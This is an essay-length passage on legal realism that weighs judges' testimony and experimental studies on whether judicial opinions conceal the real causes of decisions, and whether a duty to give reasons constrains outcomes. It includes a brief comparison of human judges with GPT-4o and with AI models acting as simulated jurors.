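Wasserstrom and MacCormick could accept all five steps and still deny that the steps discredit the decision, because they judge a decision by the argument for it, whatever its origin. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a ruling must be wrong because it began as a hunch, but it is less convincing when the ruling had a forbidden cause. A litigant who loses because the judge bears him a grudge has been wronged, even if an impartial judge could properly have ruled the same way. The same reasoning supports rules that disqualify judges with a financial stake in a case, since these rules apply before anyone knows how good the opinion will be.

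The realists can also reply that if the soundness of an opinion does not depend on how the judge reached the decision, readers should not treat the opinion as a report of how she reached it. Frank wanted opinions to be such reports. In a passage that Anderson quotes, he predicted that full disclosure of what had decided each case would expose "the bigots, the dishonest men on the bench".

Posner's advice on drafting shows how easily a reader could mistake a judge's justification for a causal explanation of the decision. He tells judges to announce the outcome at the end of the opinion, because announcing it at the beginning gives the impression that they are rationalising a result they reached for undisclosed reasons. He acknowledges that the judge will have settled the outcome, at least tentatively, before starting to write, but he doesn't consider it dishonest to put the outcome last. He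 is right if an opinion is only an argument, since nobody should then read the order of its paragraphs as a chronology of the judge's thinking. But a lawyer trying to predict the judge's next decision also needs to know what led the judge to decide this case as he did, which is why Llewellyn looked behind the paper rules.

### What judges' testimony can prove

Patricia Wald, writing in 1995 after more than fifteen years on a federal appeals court, agrees with the realists that the decision comes before the justification. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*, she writes: "Judges decide outcomes, and then tell the story". The story has to make the outcome look like a necessary consequence of the law and the facts. In one dispute over a gay man's dismissal from the Foreign Service, a panel of her court treated his sexual orientation as the ground for dismissal, while a second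 panel, working from the same record, treated his conduct as the ground. Wald considers this the most dramatic example she met of a court dictating an outcome by how it described the record. But the two panels may have sincerely read the record differently, and whether they did can't be determined from their opinions alone.

She also describes a reason for the gap that has little to do with hunches. An opinion needs the vote of at least one other judge, so most authors will give up the rationale they prefer if they must do so to win that vote. The published reason may then have persuaded the author's colleague but not the author. Law clerks, who are usually recent graduates, often write the first draft, and Posner says that they tend to see the job as writing a brief for the outcome their judge has voted for. In those cases, the clerk finds the reasons for a decision the judge has made.

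Judges can reliably report when they voted, who wrote the draft and what they conceded to win a colleague's support. Their testimony therefore shows that the conclusion sometimes comes before the published reasons, and that those reasons can change after the vote. It is much weaker evidence of what caused the vote. When Hutcheson says that a hunch decided a case, he is explaining his own choice afterwards, much as the stocking shoppers did, and he admits that the route to a decision becomes "wholly lost to view". A realist who doubts that judges describe their thinking accurately in opinions has little reason to trust them completely in law reviews. Posner says that judges who sincerely deny any influence from outside the law are fooling themselves, but he could also be mistaken about himself.

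Hutcheson was proud of his hunches and compared them to those of great scientists, so his admission lacks the persuasive force that an embarrassing one can have. These judges' accounts are also not fully independent. Wald had been Frank's law clerk, and Hutcheson, Frank and Posner all quote Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that general propositions do not decide concrete cases. They may agree because they had similar experiences of judging or because they had absorbed the same theory of it.

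Judges' testimony is weakest on unconscious bias, because judges cannot report a bias they do not know they have. Frank hoped that judges would one day write detailed autobiographies about what had swayed them, but these would also depend on the judges' self-knowledge.

### Observations that would test the claims

Better evidence would come from records judges make while deciding, and from comparisons of cases that differ in only one feature.

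| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion comes before the reasons | Private notes show a firm view of who should win before any legal ground appears | Notes show the judge undecided until a legal argument persuades her |
| The published reasons had no influence | Outcomes stay the same when the governing rule changes, and judges cite different grounds for them | Outcomes change with the rule, even when the judge dislikes the result |
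| A forbidden factor caused the decision | Outcomes change when only that factor changes | Outcomes stay the same when only that factor changes |

Researchers have run some of these comparisons on judges, but finding no difference does not prove that the factor they tested had no influence. An outcome may stay the same because the judge had two sufficient reasons and the researchers removed only one. Averages across judges can also hide the kind of bias that interested Frank. If half the judges distrust men with beards and the other half trust them too much, beards will seem to make no difference overall, even though they affect every judge. Testing Frank's version of the claim would require many decisions by the same judge.

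## Experiments on what moves judges and what their opinions say

A judge can't decide the same case twice without remembering the first time, so researchers usually test the realist claims by comparing groups of judges. They write two versions of a case that differ in one legally irrelevant fact, such as the defendant's nationality, and randomly assign each judge one version. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the fact influenced the decisions. The researchers also read the judges' written reasons to see whether any of them mention the fact.

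Suppose 80% of judges uphold a Serbian defendant's conviction and 50% uphold a Croatian defendant's conviction in an otherwise identical case. Judges who would uphold both convictions or neither don't contribute to the 30-point gap, which is the share who would uphold only the Serb's conviction minus the share who would uphold only the Croat's. Nationality therefore decided the outcome for at least 30% of judges. The experiment can't identify those judges, since each judge saw only one version. A single opinion that omits nationality thus proves little about the judge who wrote it, but if every opinion omits it, some judges must have left out a fact that changed their decision.

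### A war-crimes appeal before American judges

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges (31 according to later papers) 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army knowing it was committing war crimes. The only legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes, or whether any substantial help is enough.

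Each judge received one of two earlier appeal decisions. One favoured the defendant, but only in a definition that the court had not needed to decide its case. The other went against him, but it concerned an officer in the same organisation as the people who committed the crimes, so a judge could fairly say that it did not apply. Each judge also considered one of two fictitious defendants, an unsympathetic Serb or a sympathetic Croat. The two differed in biography and attitude as well as nationality, and none of these differences bore on the legal question.

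Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendants' characteristics. Many judges claimed to be following the precedent.

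If the 45-point gap between the defendants is accurate, nearly half the judges would have decided the other way had they been given the other defendant, and none of them said so. But with about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error is roughly 30 to 35 points in either direction. The true gap could be far smaller, and the study could have missed a 20-point effect of precedent. It therefore provides better evidence that sympathy mattered than that precedent did not.

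A weak precedent may also have no effect on judges' decisions because they recognise that it is weak, in which case they are following the law skilfully. That would not excuse judges who said they had followed the precedent.

### Chinese judges and the precedents they may not cite

China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions, apart from a small set that it selects and edits itself. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, just over half said that earlier cases barely influenced them. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) tested the influence of earlier cases by giving the same war-crimes appeal to 48 judges from Zhejiang province. They used the two weak precedents and added a strong one that matched the judges' case almost exactly. The strong precedent was the tribunal's own judgment acquitting the real general, with the names and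 some facts changed.

Judges upheld the conviction in 86% and 82% of cases under the two weak precedents, but in only 40% under the strong one. If the precedents made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The computer also logged what the judges read. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first. Yet only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, eight to follow it and six to reject it. The precedent's effect on decisions was about the same when Liu and colleagues excluded those 14.

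The American judges cited a precedent that had no detectable effect on them, while most of the Chinese judges did not cite a precedent that apparently influenced them. In both countries, the judges gave the kind of reason their legal system expects.

The Chinese omission is less troubling than the American one. The strong precedent was a legitimate ground for acquittal, and a judge may have adopted its argument about specific direction and presented it as her own. Her stated reason would then have influenced her decision, and she would have concealed only its source. Half the judges never used the term "specific direction", although several made the point in other words.

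Under the weak precedents, judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction in 17 of 19 cases and the sympathetic defendant's in 15 of 19. Under the strong precedent, they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's in three of four cases and the sympathetic defendant's in one of six. One would expect this pattern if some judges wanted to acquit the sympathetic defendant but did so only when the law gave them a good ground, like the licensing chair. Only ten judges had the strong precedent, which is far too few to establish this. But the pattern is a reason not to treat law and sympathy as competing explanations, since an outcome may depend on both.

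### How an irrelevant fact gets into a legal argument

In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) report experiments with serving Chinese judges. They confirmed that factors outside the law could influence decisions, then examined how the judges justified the biased results. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome, and did the same when deciding whether a law applied at all. They found or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

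Each of these is an ordinary step in a legal argument. Suppose a court must decide whether a driver could have foreseen an injury. A judge who pities the driver might find that he couldn't, and one who dislikes him might find that he could. A reviewer who read either opinion alone would see a normal finding, and would have to compare many opinions to discover that the finding varied with how sympathetic the driver seemed.

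The judges may have been sincere, although Liu and Li call this rationalisation. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022) surveys research on how people decide when the evidence is ambiguous. They use the evidence to reach a provisional conclusion, then reinterpret the evidence in light of that conclusion, until the two fit together. This can make them partisan while they believe they are impartial. A judge who warms to the driver may sincerely come to believe that the injury was hard to foresee. Foreseeability would then be her operative reason, as credibility was for the judge who disbelieved a witness because of his accent. The outcomes and opinions would look the same if she had instead decided to help the driver first and then searched for an argument.

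### Intuition and inadmissible influences

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) proposed a compromise between formalism and realism, an "intuitive-override" model in which judges generally decide by intuition but sometimes correct their intuitions by deliberating. They studied trial judges, whose courts resolve about 98% of American cases, while most earlier research concerned the politics of Supreme Court justices. They gave them the Cognitive Reflection Test, short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer, along with problems set in legal contexts. The judges, like other people, commonly answered by intuition.

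The legal problems tested for several known errors. In *anchoring*, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is uninformative. In *hindsight bias*, an event seems more predictable once people know it happened. Engel reports evidence of both in judges. He also cites experiments in which judges had difficulty ignoring evidence that the law told them to disregard. A judge in that situation knows about the forbidden influence and may be trying to resist it, but an opinion that says she disregarded the evidence could still be false.

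In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) review this work and conclude that judges also rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants and for those who share the judge's demographic characteristics. One study they discuss comes closer than the laboratory experiments to testing Frank's claim about individual judges, because it uses many real decisions by the same judges. Abrams and colleagues (2012) studied Cook County, Illinois, where the court assigned cases at random, and found that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants was much larger for some judges than for others. Rachlinski and Wistrich infer that some judges treat defendants of different races differently and that many do not.

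Other influences are not motives. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and laypeople. The order of the evidence affected participants' assessments, though it should not change the probability of guilt. Participants also assessed an item of evidence more extremely if they had evaluated, rather than merely read, an earlier item pointing the other way. The researchers found no sign that legal professionals were less prone to either effect than laypeople. Nobody would offer the order of the evidence as a reason for a verdict, so even an honest opinion would omit it.

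### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known claim of this sort comes from real parole hearings in Israel. Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported in 2011 that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during a session, then recovered after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

However, the judges did not hear the cases in random order. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the study alongside a 2011 reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, which attributes much of the pattern to the order of the cases. They pointed out that prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break and are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to argue that judges might also avoid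 starting a long case just before a break. Since favourable rulings take longer, this alone would make the last rulings in a session look harsher.

The pattern seems real, but its cause is disputed. Hunger or fatigue may explain part of it, though nobody has shown how much, and their effect is unlikely to be as large as the raw figures suggest.

### Judges who resisted bias

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported contrary evidence in 2016. They gave judges and members of the public problems of statutory interpretation that touched on politically divisive issues. According to Engel, the judges' own attitudes to those issues did not affect their answers, whereas laypeople's did. Kahan and colleagues attributed this to "situation sense", Llewellyn's term for the trained perception that lawyers share. The result fits Llewellyn's version of realism better than Frank's. But the study concerns ideology,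 and a judge who notices that a case is political may guard against her politics more carefully than against a liking for one of the parties.

Even the finding on sympathy has not held up consistently. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied which law applied, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. With about 30 judges in each group, the study could have missed a sympathy effect of 20 points, but it would probably have detected one of 45 points.

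A larger study also makes the effect of precedent in China look less secure. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including China, and again included a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. They found "no precedent effects". The more countries researchers examine, the more likely one is to show a striking result by chance. The Chinese finding may still be right, because a strong precedent ought to matter, but it rests on the ten judges who received one.

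### Students and AI models given the same appeal

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the American judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions varied strongly with the precedent and not with sympathy for the defendant, while the judges' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. They describe the model as a "formalist judge" because the precedent strongly affected its decisions but the portrayal of the defendant did not. Prompts designed to make it decide more like a human judge failed.

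| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of a sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | None detected, with weak precedents | 45 points |
| Chinese judges | 4 points between the weak precedents, over 40 for the strong one | 23 points, but possibly due to chance |
| US law students | Strong | No strong effect |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None found |

The comparison doesn't show that the model or the students judged better. The precedents in the American experiment were weak, so it may have been a mistake to give them so much weight. The model might also have known the material, since both the tribunal's judgment and Spamann and Klöhn's original article had been public for years when OpenAI trained it. Eric Posner himself does not expect AI to replace human judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

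A defendant's background can also affect AI models' decisions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different ideological profiles in controversial criminal cases. Wu kept the facts of each case fixed, varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement, and collected 432,000 decisions with their rationales. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient towards those who shared it. Wu had assigned the profiles, so the models may have been imitating prejudices associated with them. Even so, a change in the instructions can make an irrelevant fact affect the decision, and GPT-4o's result on one appeal may not hold in other cases.

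The experiment is much easier to run on AI models. A researcher can give a model each version of a case with no memory of the other, and repeat this thousands of times, which is impossible with a judge. However, comparing models with each other may reveal less than comparing people does. *Generative Gap Filling* found much more disagreement among human respondents than among models from different companies. Frank noticed a problem because two New York magistrates differed. If every available model had the same bias, their decisions would agree, and comparing them would not reveal it.

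### How well the experiments represent real judging

The contrast between judges and students supports Holste and Spamann's argument, in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), that only fairly realistic experiments, above all those with real judges, are likely to tell us about real courts. Judges are hard to recruit, so this research is slow and its samples are small. Liu and colleagues invited the audiences of two lectures, about 50 judges each, and 14 judges in total completed the study. Judges who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

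In a small study, such as one with 31 judges, a modest difference will not stand out from chance, so the effects that researchers notice and publish are also often overestimates. The 45-point gap between the two defendants in the United States was about half as large in China, which is not surprising given the small sample.

The judges knew that nobody would go to prison because of their decision. They worked alone, heard no oral argument, and wrote only brief reasons. In one experiment that Engel describes, panels made fewer errors than individual judges. Liu and colleagues chose international criminal law because few judges would know it, and only one of their 48 judges reported knowing anything about it. This stopped prior knowledge from distorting the results, but judges might rely more on law they have applied for years.

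Researchers usually choose cases in which the law leaves the outcome open, because an irrelevant fact is unlikely to change the outcome when it is obvious. Liu (2016) tested whether writing reasons before deciding restrains judges, and notes in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* that his close cases were unlike those judges typically meet. If Richard Posner is right that most federal appeals are easy, the experiments are about a minority of cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that scholars have probably concentrated too much on judges' failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how often politics, prejudice or other errors have skewed decisions.

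### Which realist claims the results support

The war-crimes experiments could not test the claim that judges reach the conclusion before the reasons. Judges were asked to tick "affirm" or "reverse" on a computer and then write their reasons below, but the computer did not record when they had made up their minds. Guthrie and colleagues make it plausible that judges reach an early conclusion by intuition, though their model also allows deliberation to overturn it.

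The claim that published reasons had *no influence* is too general. It may be true of the weak precedent that American judges said they were following. But those judges also gave policy reasons, which the experimenters did not vary, and the strong precedent seems to have changed outcomes in China. Holste and Spamann warn against inferring that law has little effect on decisions from evidence that something else has a large effect. Much of the variation in judges' decisions remains unexplained, and legal considerations could account for some of it.

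The experiments support the *forbidden cause* claim best, if it means only that such causes sometimes decide a case. Both American and Chinese judges were harsher on the unsympathetic defendant, though only the American difference was clearly more than chance, and sympathy had no visible effect in the accident case. These results don't show that most opinions hide a forbidden cause, but when one does affect a decision, the opinion probably won't mention it.

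It is harder to say whether the silent judges were concealing their sympathy or unaware of it. Liu and Li assume that judges know which influences are improper. If so, at least some of the omissions would be deliberate. Asking the judges afterwards would not settle this, since they would probably deny the sympathy either way.

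## Whether a duty to justify constrains the outcome

The duty to write an opinion might limit what a judge can decide, even if nobody can tell from the opinion what moved her. A judge who dislikes a defendant can't easily convict him if no legal argument supports a conviction. How much the duty protects him depends on how often the law supports only one outcome, and on whether writing reasons ever changes a judge's mind.

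### Indeterminate and underdeterminate law

In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), Lawrence Solum classifies the law in a case by which imaginable results fit the legal materials, such as statutes and precedents. The law is *determinate* if only one result fits, *indeterminate* if every result fits, and *underdeterminate* if several results fit but others do not.

If a builder finishes a house six weeks late and the contract makes him pay the owner's "reasonable" losses, a court could defensibly award £5,000 or £9,000, but it could not send him to prison. The law here is underdeterminate, meaning that it rules out some outcomes but leaves more than one open. The same is probably true of most disputes that people call indeterminate. Many writers use *legal indeterminacy* more broadly, for any case in which accepted legal materials support more than one outcome. The broader sense is more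 useful for judging what a duty to justify achieves, because a biased judge needs only two defensible outcomes to choose between.

### Failing to justify and failing to cause

In *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995), the philosopher Brian Leiter calls the law *rationally* indeterminate when legal reasons do not justify only one outcome, and *causally* indeterminate when they do not cause only one. Legal reasons may justify only one outcome without causing it, as when a bribed judge chooses a different outcome because of the money. Leiter's argument therefore needs background assumptions that exclude such judges.

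Given those assumptions, he argues that rational indeterminacy leads to causal indeterminacy. If the legal reasons justify both outcomes, they cannot explain, as reasons, why a rational judge chose one over the other, so some additional factor must have made the difference. He draws a comparison with Hume's view that if people's belief in causation has no complete rational justification, explaining why they hold it also requires something like habit or human nature.

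The legal reasons may still have eliminated every outcome but two, and the additional factor may be harmless, such as the judge's training or which brief she read first. In *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Pi goes much further, arguing that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the legally correct outcomes in any dispute. He concludes that any pattern in judges' decisions must have causes outside the law, such as interest-group politics or social conditioning. But if social conditioning includes legal training, his conclusion is compatible with judges reliably following statutes because law school taught them how.

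### The critical argument and the replies to it

Critical legal studies, a movement that began in American law schools in the 1970s, based a political criticism on the claim that legal disputes have no determinate answers. Every first-year student comes to suspect this from learning to argue both sides of every case, according to *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law*. The movement's writers argued that legal doctrine contains opposing principles and no neutral way to choose between them. Contract law, for example, holds people to their bargains but also protects them from oppressive ones.

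Mark Kelman found similar choices in criminal law. Suppose a driver has an epileptic seizure and kills a pedestrian. The driver did nothing voluntary if the court considers only the moment of the crash, but he acted voluntarily if it also considers his decision to drive knowing he had epilepsy. Kelman thought courts usually make such choices without defending them.

Coleman and Leiter treat Joseph Singer's *The Player and the Cards* as representative of the critical legal studies movement. According to the movement's critique, liberalism is committed to law that is determinate, objective and neutral. If the law is none of these things, a judge who says it required her decision is misdescribing a political choice.

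H. L. A. Hart had already answered a similar argument from the realists in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He thought general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain fringe. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly excludes a lorry but may or may not exclude a child's scooter. Having discretion over the scooter does not give judges discretion over the lorry.

Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have this kind of discretion even in hard cases. His best-known example is an 1889 decision in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no such exception. The court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin, principles have weight, and the right decision is the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, so there can be a right answer even when principles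 conflict. But a right answer that nobody can demonstrate won't do much to restrain a biased judge. If competent lawyers disagree about which principles weigh more, a reviewer will probably accept a well-written opinion for either side.

Ken Kress argued in 1989 that the law is at most moderately indeterminate, because easy cases are so common, and that this degree of indeterminacy does little damage to its legitimacy. Solum also rejects the strong thesis. He accepts that weaker versions may be true, including the claim that important cases are indeterminate, but he thinks they lack the "critical bite" of the strong one. His view seems too reassuring if the important cases are the ones where people most need protection from a judge's preferences.

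### Why litigated cases overstate indeterminacy

According to Leiter (2009), most realists claim only that legal reasoning is indeterminate in most cases that reach appeal. Hart could agree, because appeals are a very unusual sample of disputes. When both sides can predict the result, the likely loser usually pays, pleads guilty or never sues, to avoid the cost of a trial. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the standard economic account of this selection in 1984.

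Suppose the law leaves 40 of 1,000 disputes open. The parties go to court in one in twenty of the clear disputes and four in five of the open ones, so the court hears 48 clear disputes and 32 open ones. Open disputes are 4% of all disputes but 40% of the cases the court hears, and their share may rise again on appeal. A professor who mainly reads appeal opinions could therefore easily conclude that the law settles very little.

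Some clear disputes still reach court because a party is stubborn, badly advised or playing for time. Settlement also filters out clear cases only where there are two parties who can settle. A licensing board has to decide every application it receives, so its work should include many more routine cases than an appeal court's.

A judge's freedom in disputes that the law leaves open can do harm even though such disputes are rare. If everyone knows that she favours landlords whenever the law allows, tenants will accept worse settlements, so her preference will affect disputes she never hears.

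### One hundred disputes

If a judge hears 100 disputes between landlords and tenants, the law might settle 35 for the landlord and 35 for the tenant, and leave 30 open. A neutral judge would give landlords about 50 wins, their 35 plus roughly half of the open disputes. A judge who favours landlords whenever the law allows would give them 65, and could still write a defensible opinion in every case.

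The duty to justify keeps her within a range, and the number of open disputes determines its width. The table assumes that the law divides the other disputes equally between the two sides.

| Open disputes out of 100 | Landlord wins before a judge who favours tenants | Landlord wins before a judge who favours landlords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 |
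| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The bottom row represents the strong indeterminacy thesis, under which the duty to justify does not constrain the outcome at all. On Dworkin's view, the top row would apply, but only if reviewers could always recognise the right answer.

The number of open disputes also depends partly on who writes the opinion. A skilful author could make a settled dispute look open by using the techniques that Liu and Li found in biased decisions.

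A reviewer might detect this judge's bias by counting her decisions, but not by reading her opinions one at a time. If a neutral judge is equally likely to decide each open dispute either way, the chance that she would decide all 30 for landlords is about one in a billion. A more cautious biased judge, who decides 20 of the 30 for landlords, would be much harder to detect, because about one neutral judge in twenty would favour landlords at least that often by chance. The reviewer also has to know which disputes were open, and that landlords did not bring this judge better cases.

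### Opinions that "won't write"

American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a result they have reached and find that they can't. Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge quoted by Oldfather, described how he and his colleagues would read the briefs, study the record and decide to affirm or reverse, then find that they could not write an opinion for that result "in acceptable professional form".

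Having to write an opinion could restrain the judge who favours landlords in the 35 disputes that the law settles for tenants. If her first hunch is that the landlord should win, trying to write the opinion may reveal her mistake. It gives tenants no protection in the 30 open disputes, because there she could justify a ruling for either side.

Judges' anecdotes do not establish how often finding that an opinion won't write changes the outcome. In a passage that Liu quotes, Patricia Wald says it is not so unusual for judges to change the rationale or the result midway for this reason. But a judge who changes only the rationale has just found another argument for the same result.

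Judges can also avoid testing a decision by writing out their reasons. American trial judges can usually choose whether to write an opinion, and appeal courts decide some cases without one. A judge who can't write an opinion that justifies a result may therefore be able to announce the result without explaining it.

Oldfather also warns that writing can make some decisions worse. Psychologists call this *verbal overshadowing*: trying to put a judgment into words damages it. He thinks the risk is greatest when a decision depends on complicated facts and a sense of context that is hard to articulate, although he is cautious about applying laboratory results to courts. For example, a trial judge might rightly believe a witness for reasons she can't express, then change her mind because the arguments against believing him look stronger in writing. Her difficulty in writing an opinion that justified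 her first decision would then be poor evidence that the decision was wrong.

### Commitment to a general rule

Frederick Schauer identified a different constraint in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says she is taking an umbrella because it is raining implies that she would take one on other rainy days, unless something else outweighed the rain. Similarly, a judge who gives a reason commits herself, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases the same way when the reason applies to them.

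Suppose a landlord gives notice by email, and the law does not settle whether an email counts as written notice. A judge who favours landlords rules that it does. The following month, a tenant gives notice by email, and the landlord says it doesn't count. The judge must now rule for the tenant or explain why her own reason no longer applies.

The effect on her totals depends on how often each answer favours each side. Suppose the 30 open disputes raise three questions, ten times each, and one answer to each question favours landlords in seven disputes and tenants in three. If she always gives that answer, landlords win 21 of the open disputes and 56 of the 100, instead of 65. If every answer favours both sides equally often, landlords win only 50, and her preference makes no difference. But on some questions, the same answer always favours the same side. If only tenants ever complain about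 broken boilers, a rule that excuses landlords from repairing them will never count against a landlord, so she can apply it consistently and still favour landlords every time.

This constraint holds whatever her motives. Her ruling on email may have been a rationalisation, but the rule she announced can become one of her actual reasons for deciding the next case. She can weaken the commitment by distinguishing the later case on its facts, or by giving a reason so vague that it implies almost nothing, such as that notice was adequate "in all the circumstances". A reviewer who wants this protection should object to vague reasons even when the decision is clearly defensible.

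### Expected review and accountability for process

A judge who expects an appeal will avoid arguments that she thinks the higher court will reject, and an official who expects a court to review her agency's decision has the same incentive. When the law is settled, this incentive pushes them towards the outcome it requires. If the law leaves the dispute open, either outcome should survive review unless the higher court prefers one, in which case the judge may simply choose that one.

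In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people who expect to justify themselves think more carefully and self-critically only under specific conditions. They need to know before they form an opinion that someone will ask for their reasons. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask, and people should not be able to guess its views. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its views. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

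The audience should care about how people reached the decision as well as what they decided. A reviewer might ask the judge to set out the best argument for each side before ruling, and then to explain why one side prevailed. She would find it harder to meet this demand with an argument she found after deciding, although a determined judge could still set out both sides without really weighing them.

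Lerner, Tetlock and Julie Goldberg found some support for accountability in a 1998 experiment. People angered by a film clip judged unrelated negligence cases more harshly, but those who expected to explain their judgments let their anger influence the punishment less. Liu notes that other researchers have not always found that giving reasons reduces irrelevant influences.

Liu tested a weak form of accountability on Chinese judges by telling some of them that law students would discuss their opinions anonymously. In this group, 16 of 25 judges (64%) ordered an insurer to pay a claim in full, compared with 18 of the 29 judges (62%) who knew of no audience. The groups were small enough that Liu could have missed a moderate effect, and the judges had no reputation to protect because they were anonymous.

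### Judges who write before they decide

Liu's experiments on the order of reasons and decisions had more striking results. He gave serving judges from Zhejiang province a case about a poor man who was taking his wife to hospital by motorcycle after her waters broke. The man accidentally hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital and lost a lot of income. Chinese law required the man to pay in full, but sympathy for him was a reason to reduce the sum.

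One group wrote their reasons and then decided on a separate page, while the other decided first and wrote their reasons afterwards. Of those who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of 44 who decided first. The average award was about 183,000 yuan in the first group and 138,000 in the second.

Both groups had a duty to give reasons, so the duty alone cannot explain the difference. The order changed the decision for about a third of the judges, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Judges who decided first were also more confident in their decisions (69% compared with 56%). Liu thinks they had convinced themselves that their decisions were right, as Lerner and Tetlock's review would predict for people who have already committed themselves.

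However, the setting may have affected the judges in ways that have little to do with justification. In another case, a kidnapped businessman had killed an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. When Liu rewrote the legal arguments in more technical language, without adding any information, the share of judges who convicted him fell from 27 of 39 to 19 of 43. If the effect is real, legal jargon can change an outcome without providing a better reason for it.

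Liu then tested whether writing reasons before deciding reduces a known bias. He asked 145 judges whether a woman had acted in legitimate self-defence or committed manslaughter when she drove after three robbers and hit their motorcycle with her car, killing one of them. Some judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that the bribery was a matter for a separate trial. Judges either decided immediately, wrote their reasons first, or had to wait a minute before deciding.

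| Procedure | Average sentence if the file mentioned the bribe | Average sentence if it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

Judges who wrote first still took account of a fact that might provoke them when the law made it relevant. In a theft case, Liu varied whether the defendant had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Judges added about a year for this whether they wrote first or decided immediately.

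The evidence on bias is weaker than it appears from the averages. Each group had only about two dozen judges. The reduction in bias from writing first was only marginally significant, and the reduction from waiting narrowly missed even that standard. The results for convictions were also less clear than those for sentences. When the file mentioned the bribe, the conviction rate was about 15 percentage points higher among judges who decided immediately, about 14 points higher among those who waited, and slightly lower among those who wrote first. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

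If waiting works about as well as writing, much of the benefit comes from having to think for longer, and a court could get it without anyone reading the reasons. But a duty to publish an opinion does not guarantee even this benefit if the judge can decide first or give the writing to someone else. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) added an experiment on delegated writing, modelled on judges who have law clerks write their opinions, and found that delegation reinforced judges' biases. One likely explanation is that a judge who delegates never has to work through the weak points in her argument, and then receives a fluent defence of what she already thought.

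### Written reasons and formalism

Writing justifications may also lead judges to favour outcomes that are easy to defend. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments that included hard cases, in which a legal rule conflicts with what would be fair to the parties. According to Katz's summary, judges who write justifications tend to follow formal legal rules instead of using their discretion to reach a fair outcome.

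This may be what happened in Liu's motorcycle case. Judges can justify full compensation with a standard legal argument, while mercy towards a frightened husband is harder to put into legal terms. Liu correctly describes full compensation as the law-abiding decision, but someone who thinks the law is too harsh on poor defendants might prefer the judges who decided first. Writing reasons seems to move judges towards the rule, and whether that improves their decisions depends on whether the rule is a good one.

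In another study, Katz found that sympathy for a litigant unconsciously affected how judges interpreted the law. Instructing them to follow the plain meaning of the text significantly reduced this effect. In the landlord example, such an instruction would settle some open disputes and so leave a biased judge less discretion. It would also settle some of them badly, because the plain meaning of a rule sometimes produces a result nobody intended.

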